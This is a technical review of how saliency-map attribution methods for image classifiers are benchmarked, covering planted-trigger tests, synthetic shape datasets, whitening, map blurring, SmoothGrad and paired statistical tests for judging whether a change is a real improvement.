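The comparison with the edge detector depends on the measure too. In a later version of the paper, Casper and colleagues added a second network, VGG-19, and replaced the absolute difference with a correlation, which is unaffected by rescaling a map or adding a constant to it. With these changes, occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME and a few others beat it on average, but not by much. Occlusion came out ahead under both measures, which is better evidence for it than either result alone. But a large patch suits a method that covers patches, and Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is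 known to struggle with small features and with sets of features.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used planted triggers to avoid having to choose a fill value. Their benchmark, BackX, starts with a clean image and a copy containing a trigger that makes the network give a wrong answer. An attribution method produces a map for that wrong answer, and the tester replaces the top-ranked pixels in the copy with the pixels at the same positions in the clean image. If the replaced pixels cover the trigger, the wrong answer should disappear. The altered image is a mixture of two very similar images, so it is probably closer to the network's training images than one with grey or black holes.

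The tester also checks whether the network returns to its original answer. Without this check, a method could score well by finding pixels that disrupt any prediction. All nine methods in the study were better at removing the wrong answer than at restoring the right one.

Yang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of traffic signs. When the trigger was a half-transparent watermark, methods based on pixel gradients generally beat Grad-CAM and a related method that also produces coarse maps. This nearly reverses the ranking from the pointing game on ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM was close to the top and the gradient near the bottom. A coarse map is good enough to hit a large object, but it puts many of its top pixels outside the target when the target is a fine pattern. Among the finer methods, relatives of integrated gradients did best on the traffic signs,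 while the gradient and its relatives did best on CIFAR-10.

These rankings depend on how the methods are configured. The gradient and its relatives consistently did better when Yang and colleagues ignored the signs of the attribution scores, whereas Grad-CAM's results hardly changed. Results also depended on whether a method explained the class probability or the raw output from which the network computes it. They chose a configuration for each group of methods partly from these results and then used it for the final comparison on the same benchmark, which may make every group look better than it is. They left out methods that hide or perturb parts of the image, citing the computation required and doubts about reliability, so their BackX results can't confirm the success of occlusion.

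### Very small shapes on crowded backgrounds

Coarse maps should do worst when the object is tiny. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic dataset with this in mind in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. Its six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. The shapes, some of them very small, appear in random colours, sizes and positions on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books.

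The mask is more credible here than on photographs because all classes share the same backgrounds, so the scenery gives no clue to the class. The test images also use scenes that the networks have not seen. Four networks, two older convolutional designs and two recent designs, still reached about 99% accuracy.

The measure is the cosine similarity between a map a and the mask m:

cos(a, m) = Σᵢ aᵢmᵢ / (√Σᵢ aᵢ² · √Σᵢ mᵢ²)

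On a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell of a map from a 7 × 7 layer is 32 pixels wide. If a 16 × 16 shape lies inside one cell and the map marks exactly that cell, the similarity is 256 / (32 × 16) = 0.5. No map with cells this size can score higher for this shape, even when it marks the correct location. With cells 4 pixels wide, the limit can rise to 1.

Domeniconi and colleagues took the Grad-CAM-style maps from an early, finer layer, so their experiment doesn't show how badly the usual coarse maps would do. They used the set mainly to compare metrics, by checking how well each metric's scores for ten attribution methods correlated with the maps' similarity to the mask. Average drop, a widely used metric, did worst. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls, so a map that keeps the entire image gets a perfect score.

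Their own metric, ARCC, did best. It combines ROAD with a measure of stability and a reward for marking little of the image. That reward may particularly suit a collection of small shapes. On a different synthetic set, of birds with removable parts, ARCC and plain ROAD were statistically tied.

### Is a harder test more valid?

A test can be hard for reasons that have little to do with explaining real networks. Kim and colleagues argue that their simple images give a rough upper limit on a method's performance, because a method that fails on white boxes is unlikely to succeed on photographs. The drop with stadium backgrounds supports this. But the argument holds only if the simple images pose no difficulty that photographs lack. LIME, for instance, did worse on the 64 × 64 version of XAI-TRIS than on the 8 × 8 version, which suggests that its default settings didn't suit the larger images.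 Clark and colleagues concede that a benchmark like theirs might lead people to reject a method that works well for its real purpose.

A method's ranking on one benchmark carries over to another even less reliably than its failures do. The Laplace filter ranked first on sharp-edged shapes, but none of its highest scores fell on the diffuse lesions in the brain scans.

Small networks are a concern mainly for XAI-TRIS, whose convolutional network has at most 32 filters per layer. In the rigid-motion task, this network's maps were much better than the fully connected network's, although both networks correctly classified nearly all images with correlated noise. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found the same drop on AlexNet and VGG-16 as on their own small network, and the tests with triggers used standard network designs.

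Planting a region also doesn't guarantee that the network uses all of it. One block may be enough to tell a T from an L, and a network could recognise a smiley face by its yellow colour. Clark and colleagues therefore include the share of mass inside the mask, which doesn't penalise a map for marking only part of the shape. Precision and trigger recall, the share of the trigger that the top pixels cover, do penalise it. With BackX, making the trigger more visible did not raise recall. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network learns a clear trigger with little change to its weights. Perhaps it relies on only a few of the trigger's pixels, and a faithful map would then leave out the rest.

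The hardest disagreement is about suppressors. Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so by their definition a map that marks a suppressor is wrong. They argue that people use saliency maps to find out what is related to the outcome. A doctor who sees a bright spot in healthy tissue may conclude that the tissue has something to do with the disease, even though the network only uses it to correct for noise.

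The same map can be right by the standard of faithfulness. If the network subtracts a background pixel, changing that pixel changes the output. An engineer who wants to know why a classifier fails under new lighting needs to see this dependence, because it could be the cause. Clark and colleagues reply that faithfulness measures are also susceptible to suppressors and can't replace a test of whether the marked features are related to the class. This is a good argument against using faithfulness to find features related to a disease, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the pixel.

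PatternLocal is a middle case. It compares the features with the approximated model's output rather than the true class, because Gjølbye and colleagues want to explain the model, not the task. Yet by design it gives low scores to some pixels on which the model's output depends. The method that scores better on XAI-TRIS is therefore more useful to the doctor but may be less useful to the engineer.

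## Does whitening the inputs or smoothing the maps improve explanations?

Whitening linearly transforms the input features so that they are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Since suppressor variables depend on correlated pixels, whitening the images before training might keep these variables out of the saliency maps.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whitening on XAI-TRIS, the benchmark that hides tetrominoes in noise. Whitening raised the scores, but a two-feature calculation shows that a suppressor can fade from the saliency map while the model still relies on it.

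### Five transforms

A whitening matrix W turns an image x into new features u = Wx. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, the new features are white when

WΣWᵀ = I

Many matrices satisfy this equation, because rotating white features leaves them white. The choice matters for saliency maps because each new feature must correspond to one pixel for its attribution score to be shown at that pixel's position.

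The study compared five transforms. The first three split a matrix M into its eigenvectors U and eigenvalues D, so that M = UDUᵀ, and then transform the data with W = UD^(−1/2)Uᵀ. This rescales the data along the eigenvectors and rotates it back, which keeps each new feature similar to its corresponding pixel.

- Sphering uses the covariance matrix as M.
- Symmetric orthogonalisation uses the overlap matrix, which contains the average products of pixel values without first subtracting the means.
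- Optimal signal preservation uses the correlation matrix.
- Cholesky whitening writes Σ as LLᵀ, where L is a lower triangular matrix, and uses W = L⁻¹. The first pixel only changes its scale, the second loses whatever it shares with the first, the third loses whatever it shares with the first two, and so on.
- Partial regression predicts each pixel from all the others and keeps only the prediction error. The errors usually remain correlated, so this is not whitening in the strict sense.

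The first three methods are more similar than they look. The study centres the data first, which makes the overlap matrix equal to the covariance matrix, so symmetric orthogonalisation should do the same as sphering. The version of symmetric orthogonalisation used in the experiments also rescales the features by their standard deviations, and its results were nearly identical to those of optimal signal preservation. If all three methods do well, their results shouldn't be treated as three independent findings.

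### Scores before and after whitening

Each of the four XAI-TRIS tasks had 10,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The correlated noise came from a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, which is very wide for images of this size. Clark and colleagues used a linear model, a fully connected network and a small convolutional network. They trained new models for each whitened version of the data and required a test accuracy of at least 80%. They scored the maps from 16 attribution methods by precision and earth mover's distance.

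Averaged over tasks, models and methods, precision was lower with correlated noise than with independent noise. Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation brought both scores back almost to the level for independent noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression sometimes helped, but less. In the averaged maps, symmetric orthogonalisation likewise concentrated the attribution on the tetrominoes, while Cholesky whitening and partial regression left much of it elsewhere. Cholesky whitening may have done worse because of the pixel order, which ran row by row from the top left and is one of a vast number of possible orders.

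Results vary a lot around these averages. Comparing all 16 methods with and without symmetric orthogonalisation, Clark and colleagues report only a "slight increase" in both scores, and the gains were not consistent across methods or models. A slight increase can still be a nearly complete recovery if the correlated noise did little damage. They also chose symmetric orthogonalisation for this comparison because its maps had looked best on the same benchmark, so the results may overstate its benefit.

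More seriously, every transform needs a newly trained model. The new model has different weights and may have learned a different rule, so a better map may just reflect a model that is easier to explain. The accuracy requirement doesn't rule this out, because models with 82% and 100% accuracy both meet it.

The maps also leave out the whitening step, because attribution starts from the whitened features. In the comparison of network layers, too, several methods localised better when they had less of the network to explain. Explaining the complete system would mean treating whitening as the network's first layer and scoring the original pixels.

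Some of the gain may be unrelated to the model. Blurred noise varies slowly across the image, whereas a tetromino has sharp edges. Whitening shrinks the directions in which the data vary most and stretches the others, so it probably makes the tetromino stand out. Methods that multiply by the feature value, such as input×gradient, could then improve regardless of what the model had learned.

### A suppressor in two dimensions

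The paper also analyses a problem with two features. The class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂

where η₁ and η₂ are Gaussian noise. Let both noises have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second feature then contains no information about the class, while the first alone gives an accuracy of 84%.

The best linear classifier multiplies the inverse of the noise covariance by the difference between the class means:

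w ∝ Σ_η⁻¹ (2, 0)ᵀ ∝ (1, −0.8)ᵀ

The model computes x₁ − 0.8x₂, which cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36 and raises the accuracy to 95%. The gradient therefore gives a large score to x₂, which is unrelated to the class.

Now apply sphering. The class signal adds 1 to the variance of x₁, so the data covariance has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Its inverse square root gives the new features

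u₁ ≈ 0.80x₁ − 0.30x₂ and u₂ ≈ −0.30x₁ + 1.18x₂

Because u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the best weights are proportional to the difference between their class means. The class shifts u₁ by 0.80 and u₂ by −0.30 (or by the opposite amounts), so the weights are proportional to about (1, −0.37).

The second weight is less than half its former size relative to the first, so a gradient map would look better. But u₂ is no longer the suppressor, because it contains some of x₁ and therefore some class signal. A classifier that used only u₂ would be right 62% of the time. XAI-TRIS counts a feature as important if it is statistically associated with the class, so by that definition a map should mark u₂.

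The model's use of the original features hasn't changed either. Substituting the formulas for u₁ and u₂ into the new classifier gives x₁ − 0.8x₂ again, up to a constant factor. An invertible linear transform can't change the best decision rule, only how the rule is split between the features.

The table below shows the same calculation for the other transforms. It omits the scale of the new features, and the weights apply to features rescaled to unit variance, except in the first row.

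| Transform | New first feature | New second feature | Second weight ÷ first weight | Accuracy from second feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ | x₂ | −0.80 | 50% |
| Sphering | x₁ − 0.37x₂ | x₂ − 0.25x₁ | −0.37 | 62% |
| Optimal signal preservation | x₁ − 0.44x₂ | x₂ − 0.22x₁ | −0.31 | 60% |
| Cholesky, x₁ first | x₁ | x₂ − 0.40x₁ | −0.69 | 71% |
| Cholesky, x₂ first | x₁ − 0.80x₂ | x₂ | 0 | 50% |
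| Partial regression | x₁ − 0.80x₂ | x₂ − 0.40x₁ | 0 | 71% |

Clark and colleagues derive the weights for general variances and correlations, and treat a non-zero second weight as a sign that the suppressor remains. By this measure, they conclude that only partial regression removes it. Partial regression's first new feature is x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is the entire decision rule, so the second gets no weight. But the suppressor is now part of the first feature, where a map can't show it separately. The second feature gets a score of zero even though it predicts the class fairly well.

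Their result for Cholesky whitening with x₂ first also appears to be wrong. They report non-zero weights for both features, but their formula seems to reverse the order of the features while leaving the class means in the original order. With both reversed, x₂ gets a weight of exactly zero.

With more features, partial regression loses this advantage because each prediction error depends on all the other features. This fits its weak results on the images. Cholesky whitening could still help if all the background pixels came first, but that ordering requires knowing which pixels are background, and someone who knew that would have little need for a saliency map.

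The calculation also casts some doubt on the image scores. Whitening mixes neighbouring pixels, so it can carry class signal from the tetromino into the background, but the mask covers only the tetromino's original pixels. If a model given whitened images used the displaced signal, a faithful map would score lower for showing it. The scores may therefore understate the quality of some maps as well as overstate that of others.

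### Blurring a finished map

Processing a finished map doesn't require a new model, so any change in the score must come from the processing. In 2022, Rao and colleagues proposed a simple version that blurs integrated gradients and input×gradient maps with a Gaussian filter. In their extended study, they tried filters up to K = 257 pixels wide, with a standard deviation of K/4.

On VGG19, which has no batch normalisation, the blur clearly raised both methods' scores on the grid pointing game, and wider filters generally raised them more. With the widest filter, integrated gradients at the input pixels scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. That filter is wider than a grid cell, which is 224 pixels wide.

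Smoothing raises the grid score largely because positive and negative values cancel. Suppose half the pixels in the right cell score +1.2 and the other half −1.0, while in each of the three wrong cells half score +1.0 and half −1.1. The grid score ignores negative values, so the right cell gets 1.2 / (1.2 + 3 × 1.0) = 0.29, barely above the chance level of 0.25. A blur that averages the scores within each cell removes this noise without changing the cell means. Every pixel in the right cell becomes +0.1 and every pixel in the others −0.05, so the grid score rises to 1.

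For input×gradient on a ReLU network, the scores in a region add up to the region's contribution to the output, apart from the effect of biases. Blurring averages these scores, so a blurred map shows which regions, rather than which individual pixels, support the class on balance.

On networks with batch normalisation, blurring still improved integrated gradients but no longer improved input×gradient. VGG19 with added batch normalisation behaved like the ResNets, so the rest of the ResNet design is probably not the cause. Rao and colleagues think that batch normalisation, which centres the values inside the network around zero, makes the sign of each contribution more or less random and moves the useful information into the biases.

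Blurring also made integrated gradients agree more with Grad-CAM about which images were easy or hard. On VGG19, blurring with a filter 129 pixels wide raised the rank correlation between the localisation scores of integrated gradients at the pixels and Grad-CAM at the last layer from 0.30 to 0.78. On ResNet-152, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.48.

Smoothing lowers the score on DiFull, the grid test with disconnected cells, because the blur spreads attribution across cell borders into pixels that can't affect the output. Rao and colleagues describe the drop as slight. For a map spread evenly over its cell, a filter 129 pixels wide should lower a perfect score to about 0.90, and one 257 pixels wide to about 0.80. That may be acceptable to a user who wants to know which of four pictures supports a class, but not to one who needs the exact edge of a region.

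They also compared the blur with SmoothGrad on VGG11 and ResNet-18, using the best of several noise levels for SmoothGrad. Blurring the finished map gave better grid scores in every case except input×gradient on ResNet-18, and it needs no extra passes through the network.

### ROAR's preference for blur

Some gains from blurring are harder to justify, because ROAR, which removes the pixels a map ranks highest and retrains the network, seems to favour blurred maps simply because they are blurred. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from the bird photographs in CUB-200. Neither choice uses the model. The table shows the retrained network's accuracy; lower accuracy counts as a better ROAR score.

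| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A rectangle may remove the whole bird, so a map that selects solid areas has an advantage even if it selects them at random.

Song and colleagues then processed the saliency maps with either a mild Gaussian blur or a filter that replaces each pixel with the maximum of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. They made 81 comparisons, using three image collections, nine maps (including baselines) and three proportions of pixels removed. The blur improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the score on ROAD, the variant with infilling, in 78. The maximum filter improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. The comparisons aren't independent and some of the differences are small, but their direction is consistent except for Grad-CAM, whose maps are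 already coarse and gave mixed results.

Both filters see only the map, so they can't add anything about the model. The data processing inequality makes this precise. Let Z stand for the model and the attribution method, X for the image, A for the map and Ã for the processed map. Then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

For a given image, the processed map contains at most as much information about the model as the original. A better ROAR score therefore doesn't prove that a map contains more of this information.

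The blurred map isn't necessarily worse. In the grid example, blurring destroyed information but made the remaining evidence easier to see. Noise can also spoil a map's pixel ranking even when the map as a whole is informative. If blurring the map lowers the accuracy measured by ROAR, the removed regions may be better chosen, more solid, or both, and the score doesn't separate the two.

The grid pointing game is less open to this objection. A random map would still average 0.25 after blurring, so the gains for integrated gradients on that test must come from something in the maps, not just from their smoothness.

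### Absolute values

Another common step is to drop the signs of the scores. Squaring them, as ROAR studies often do, gives the same ranking as taking absolute values.

This makes sense for the plain gradient. A negative gradient only means that brightening the pixel would lower the output. If a model recognises a class by a dark spot at x₁, with f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − 3x₁, the signed gradient ranks x₁ last and the absolute gradient ranks it first.

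It also helped the gradient in the planted-trigger tests. For integrated gradients and similar methods, Yang and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the image collection and shrank as the average pixel value fell. They suggest that darker images are closer to the black baseline, so the gradients fluctuate less along the path. That is plausible, but the three collections differ in much more than brightness.

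Taking absolute values merges evidence for the class with evidence against it. In the grid example, taking them before the blur would leave 1.1 in the correct cell and 1.05 in each of the others, lowering the score from 1 to 0.26. Absolute values can also make a method look as if it ignores the model, as they did for input×gradient in Adebayo and colleagues' weight test.

Absolute values therefore suit someone looking for every pixel that affects the output in either direction, but not someone who wants to know which object supports the class.

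### Stability and fidelity under SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the maps from noisy copies of an image. This smooths the model's behaviour around that image rather than smoothing the map, so two neighbouring pixels can still get very different scores.

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) tested how noise averaging affects the stability of saliency maps. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of ImageNet's training data, with 500,000 images each, and compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. One measure was structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. The other was the number of pixels in both maps' top 500 divided by the number in at least one. They also applied noise averaging to integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

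| Method | Structural similarity, plain / smoothed | Overlap of top 500 pixels, plain / smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.163 / 0.227 | 0.061 / 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 / 0.326 | 0.085 / 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 / 0.846 | 0.110 / 0.158 |

For the gradient, an overlap of 0.122 means that the maps share roughly 109 of their top 500 pixels, up from 57, but most of the top pixels still differ. Smoothing also increased the overlap between maps from networks of different designs, though in one such comparison it lowered the structural similarity of the integrated gradients maps.

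Smoothing reduces fidelity, which Ye and Farnia define as closeness to the unsmoothed map. They prove that the average distance from the plain gradient is at most proportional to the noise level σ, and that their upper limit on instability falls as σ grows. Both results are only upper limits, but the same trends appeared in their experiments. The drop in instability is a weaker result than it sounds, because distances between maps also fall if all the scores shrink. The overlap of the top pixels doesn't have this problem.

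Fidelity in this sense differs from faithfulness. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad can each predict a model's output accurately, but for input changes of different sizes. For example, the one-input model f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) has a steady rise with small ripples. At x = 0 the gradient is 6, while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 averages out the ripples and returns almost exactly 1. If x rises from 0 by 0.001, the output rises by 0.006, as the gradient predicts. If x rises by 0.5, the output rises by 0.49, which is close to SmoothGrad's prediction of 0.5 and far from the gradient's prediction of 3.

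Ye and Farnia recommend choosing the noise level to suit the purpose. A map used to debug one network's mistake needs to stay close to that network's gradient, even if another network would give a different map. But someone using the network to learn about a disease needs a result that doesn't depend on which patients happened to be in the training set.

### Training the model for smoother maps

A third approach keeps the attribution method and changes the model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) start from adversarial training, which makes a network robust to adversarial examples. They argue that gradient maps are unstable where the gradient changes quickly, and that adversarial training should reduce these changes.

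They also add a block that smooths the network's internal feature maps. For a feature map A and a Gaussian filter G, it computes

A + Conv(G(A))

where Conv is a learned layer that mixes the channels at each position. The original A stays in the sum so that the network doesn't lose fine detail.

They compared three versions of each network on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives their ImageNette results for plain gradient maps. Sparsity is higher when a few pixels have most of the attribution. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the network's outputs, so lower is better. A higher ROAD score is better here.

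| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Accuracy on adversarial images | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ROAD score | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, especially on the other two collections, and less sensitive to noise added to the image. But it worsened output instability, and the smoothing block only partly reversed this. For the plain gradient, ordinary training still had the lowest instability of the three on every collection. With a mean or median filter in the block instead, instability on ImageNette fell below the level for ordinary training.

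The ROAD results are mixed. The smoothing block raised the score for the gradient on ImageNette but lowered the score for integrated gradients on Fashion MNIST, from 0.32 with ordinary training to 0.28. Comparing these scores across networks is risky because networks also differ in how altered pixels affect them.

All three columns use the same gradient formula, so the explanation method hasn't improved. The map is cleaner because the new network has a simpler gradient. The new network resists adversarial images somewhat better but makes about nine times as many errors on ordinary ImageNette images, so whether it is better depends on its use. Its cleaner map doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier, because it doesn't show what that classifier used.

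Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who didn't know which network had produced which map. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the map gave them enough information. Their ratings averaged 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with smoothing. Their trust in the classification, based on the map, averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. They trusted the ordinary networks least, although those networks were right about 90% of the time on these two datasets, compared with about 80% for the others.

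## How can we tell whether a change is a real improvement?

Suppose a researcher blurs an attribution method's maps and reruns the pointing game on 2,000 images. The hits rise from 1,840 (92%) to 1,860 (93%). These totals alone don't show whether the blurred maps are better explanations. The checks below are in the order a researcher would need them, and most come before the final scores.

### State the goal in advance

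Metrics conflict so often that someone who chooses the goal after seeing the results will nearly always find a score that rose. *Playing the Network Backward* addresses this by tuning each adjustable method twice, once for localisation and once for removal tests, and reporting both.

The researcher should also specify which kind of input the change is meant to help, because a benefit for a small share of the images almost disappears in the average. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 images show small objects, the kind the researcher wants to improve, and the blur raises the hits on these from 120 to 140 without changing the rest. The hit rate then rises by 10 points on small objects but only 1 point overall.

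Some changes also alter what the map means, which is why Sarpong and Commey want papers to report choices such as the baseline. If a researcher replaces the black baseline of integrated gradients with a grey one, the new map explains the model's output relative to a grey image instead of a black one, and a higher score may show only that this comparison suits the test better.

### Measure the headroom

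The lower reference point is the score of a map that ignores the model, such as a random map, an edge filter or a blob in the centre of the image. If the centre blob hits 1,400 of the 2,000 objects, the original method's 1,840 hits are 440 more than the blob's.

The upper limit takes more work to estimate. In the pointing game, the researcher can inspect the 160 misses. Suppose that in 100 of them the box is wrong or the network failed to recognise the object. The practical ceiling is then roughly 1,900 hits, and the blur's gain is a third of the remaining 60 misses instead of an eighth of 160. If the test has a known mask, the researcher can estimate the ceiling by reducing the mask to the method's resolution and scoring it as a map.

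Nobody knows the best removal order for a real network, but optimising the deletion score directly gives a score that the best order must at least match. On ViT-B/16, *Learn to Rank* reports deletion scores (lower is better) of 0.186 for integrated gradients, 0.142 for the best competing method and 0.122 for its own method after three optimisation steps on each image, so 0.142 was not the lowest achievable score.

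### Change one thing at a time

A new attribution method should be tested on the same model as the old one. If the model is new, as with whitened inputs or adversarial training, the researcher should apply the same method to both models, using images that both classify correctly. Any gain is then a difference between the two models, not an improvement in the method. If both the method and the model have changed, scoring all four combinations of old and new shows where the gain comes from.

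Comparing one network from each training method is weak evidence about the methods, since two networks trained the same way can have quite different maps. Training five networks with each method is better. If all five networks trained with the new method score higher than all five trained with the old one, a rank test gives p = 0.008, however many images went into each score.

The maps being compared should also match in resolution, sign handling and layer. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values of every map, rescaled them from 0 to 1, and used a standard layer for Grad-CAM without searching for a better one. Using the same processing can still favour some methods, because taking absolute values merges evidence for and against the class. When the signs matter, the researcher should score the maps both with and without absolute values.

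Nishankar and colleagues also omitted AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, from the results for six of their seven transformers. The software has no specific rules for the kinds of attention in those models and would have used generic ones, so a low score would have come from running the wrong algorithm.

### Apply the change to a map that ignores the model

A change such as a blur, a threshold or a coarser grid works on any map, so the researcher can also apply it to a random map and an edge filter's map as negative controls. If their scores rise too, the change helps maps score well for reasons unrelated to the model.

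A blur can produce such a gain because of how the software handles image borders. If the program treats everything beyond the border as zero, a corner pixel's blurred score is about a quarter of what it would be in the middle, because only about a quarter of its neighbourhood lies inside the image. If all the scores are positive, a very wide blur then turns even a random map into a smooth one that peaks near the centre. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, the blurred map's pointing score would approach 69.6%, the score of a map that always marks the centre.

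Some changes are inside the attribution method and can't be applied to an edge filter. To test one of these, a researcher can run both versions of the method on a network with random weights. *Playing the Network Backward* tested LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches of similar pixels, by replacing the weights of VGG-16 with random numbers and comparing the edges in the maps from before and after. The correlation was still about 0.86 for both methods because the patches come from the image. Switching from pixels to such patches could therefore add object outlines to a map even if the network had learned nothing.

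If the control gains nothing, that rules out one explanation for the real map's gain, but it doesn't prove that the real map became more faithful. A partial gain in the control is harder to interpret, because the two maps start from different scores and a one-point gain may not mean the same thing for both.

### Tune on separate images

Suppose a researcher tries 20 blur widths, all exactly as good as no blur, and keeps the one with the best score on the test images. If the standard error of each gain is 0.6 points and the errors are independent, the chosen width will appear about 1.1 points better than no blur on average, which is as large as the gain in the example.

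*Playing the Network Backward* chose all settings on 50 images and tested the winners once on 565 others. It compared 2,021 settings in total, but the number varied by method. On ViT-B/16, it tried 672 settings of its own LRP variant, 15 of a standard version of LRP and one of the gradient. Testing on separate images prevents lucky results on the first 50 from inflating the final scores, but a method with more settings to choose from still has an advantage.

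The researchers therefore added a harder check on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They retuned the competing methods on the new collection but kept the old settings for their own. Their method still placed the largest share of its mass inside the masks, 0.459 compared with 0.413 for the best competitor.

### Add a different kind of metric

A second metric used to check the change should have room for scores to rise and should not share the first metric's weaknesses. If the first metric is a pointing test, then a removal test or a test with planted evidence is more informative than another comparison with the same bounding boxes.

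The LRP variant in *Playing the Network Backward* shows what a second metric can reveal. Lowering its main setting, a temperature, concentrates relevance on the strongest paths through the network. The table compares the standard setting with the one chosen for localisation on ViT-B/16.

| Measure | Standard setting | Setting chosen for localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mass inside the mask | 0.509 | 0.711 |
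| Pointing game | 0.724 | 0.825 |
| Share of the top 1,000 pixels inside the mask | 0.699 | 0.788 |
| Pixel removal, first 20% (lower is better) | 6.97 | 7.48 |
| Patch removal (lower is better) | 4.85 | 5.11 |
| Largest change under input noise (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.729 |

All three localisation scores improved and the other three got worse. The researchers warn that sharper maps can leave out evidence outside the object that the network uses, which would explain the worse removal scores. The new setting is better for finding the object, but the data don't show that it explains the network better.

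Gevaert and colleagues used a pilot study of 64 ImageNet images to choose their metrics. Grad-CAM then beat DeepSHAP on most of the chosen metrics but lost clearly on two removal tests. A researcher who used only one metric could have reported either method as better, depending on the metric.

### Count the images that changed

The two versions of a method run on the same images, so the comparison should be paired. Images that both versions hit, or both miss, don't show which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If b images change from a miss to a hit and c change from a hit to a miss, the statistic is

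χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The rise from 1,840 to 1,860 hits can come about in many ways. The table shows two of them.

| | 80 gained, 60 lost | 30 gained, 10 lost |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain | 20 images | 20 images |
| McNemar's statistic | 2.86 | 10 |
| p-value | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 95% interval for the gain | −0.2 to 2.2 points | 0.4 to 1.6 points |

If the versions were equally good, each changed image would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. Getting 80 heads in 140 tosses is not very unusual, but 30 in 40 is. The totals are the same in both columns, but only the right-hand column is good evidence of an improvement.

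A test that ignored the pairing would give p = 0.23 in both cases. *Playing the Network Backward* uses McNemar's test with a small correction that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Here, that would raise the p-values to 0.11 and 0.003. When only a few images change, an exact binomial test, which treats each changed image as a fair coin toss, is safer.

A paper that reports only total hits doesn't allow this test. Publishing the result for each image would let readers run it themselves.

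### Scores on a continuous scale

For scores such as the share of mass inside a mask, Gevaert and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, because the scores depend heavily on the image and may not follow a normal distribution. The tester subtracts the old score from the new one for each image, drops the zeros and ranks the remaining differences by absolute size. W is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences. If the change has no effect, positive and negative signs are equally likely at every rank, so W averages n(n + 1)/4 for n nonzero differences.

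Ranking limits the influence of extreme images, which can greatly distort an average. Nishankar and colleagues report an average instability of 73.5 for VarGrad on one transformer, where most other methods scored below 2, and attribute such values to a small number of extreme results.

Limiting the influence of extreme values can also hide a real loss. Suppose a change raises the score by 0.01 on 80 images and lowers it by 0.10 on 20. The Wilcoxon statistic W is 3,240, compared with an expected 2,525, which indicates a significant improvement (p = 0.009). But the average score falls by 0.012, and a test of the average indicates a significant decline (p = 0.006).

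Both results are correct because the change helps most images a little and harms a few a lot. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand whether the typical image or the average matters. *Playing the Network Backward* tests the average with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new sets of images from the existing ones and recomputes the difference.

Gevaert and colleagues also report the share of images on which one method beats the other, here 80%. This share is easy to understand, but it too omits the size of the losses.

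### Correcting for many comparisons

A researcher who runs 20 independent tests of a useless change has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. Holm's correction, which *Playing the Network Backward* uses, guards against this. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. That p-value and all larger ones count as not significant.

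Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.002, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2. The smallest is below its limit of 0.0125, but 0.02 is above the next limit of 0.0167, so only one result is significant after correction, although three were below 0.05. The result with 30 gains and 10 losses would still be significant if its p-value were the smallest of 31. The correction works only if the researcher counts every test, including those left out of the paper.

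### When there is no significant difference

A large p-value doesn't show that two methods are equally good. Suppose that on a test of 2,000 images, a new version gets 60 right that the old one missed, but misses 60 others that the old one got right. On a test of 200 images, both counts are 6. McNemar's statistic is 0 in both cases, so the p-value is 1, but the 90% interval for the difference is ±0.9 points in the larger test and ±2.8 points in the smaller one.

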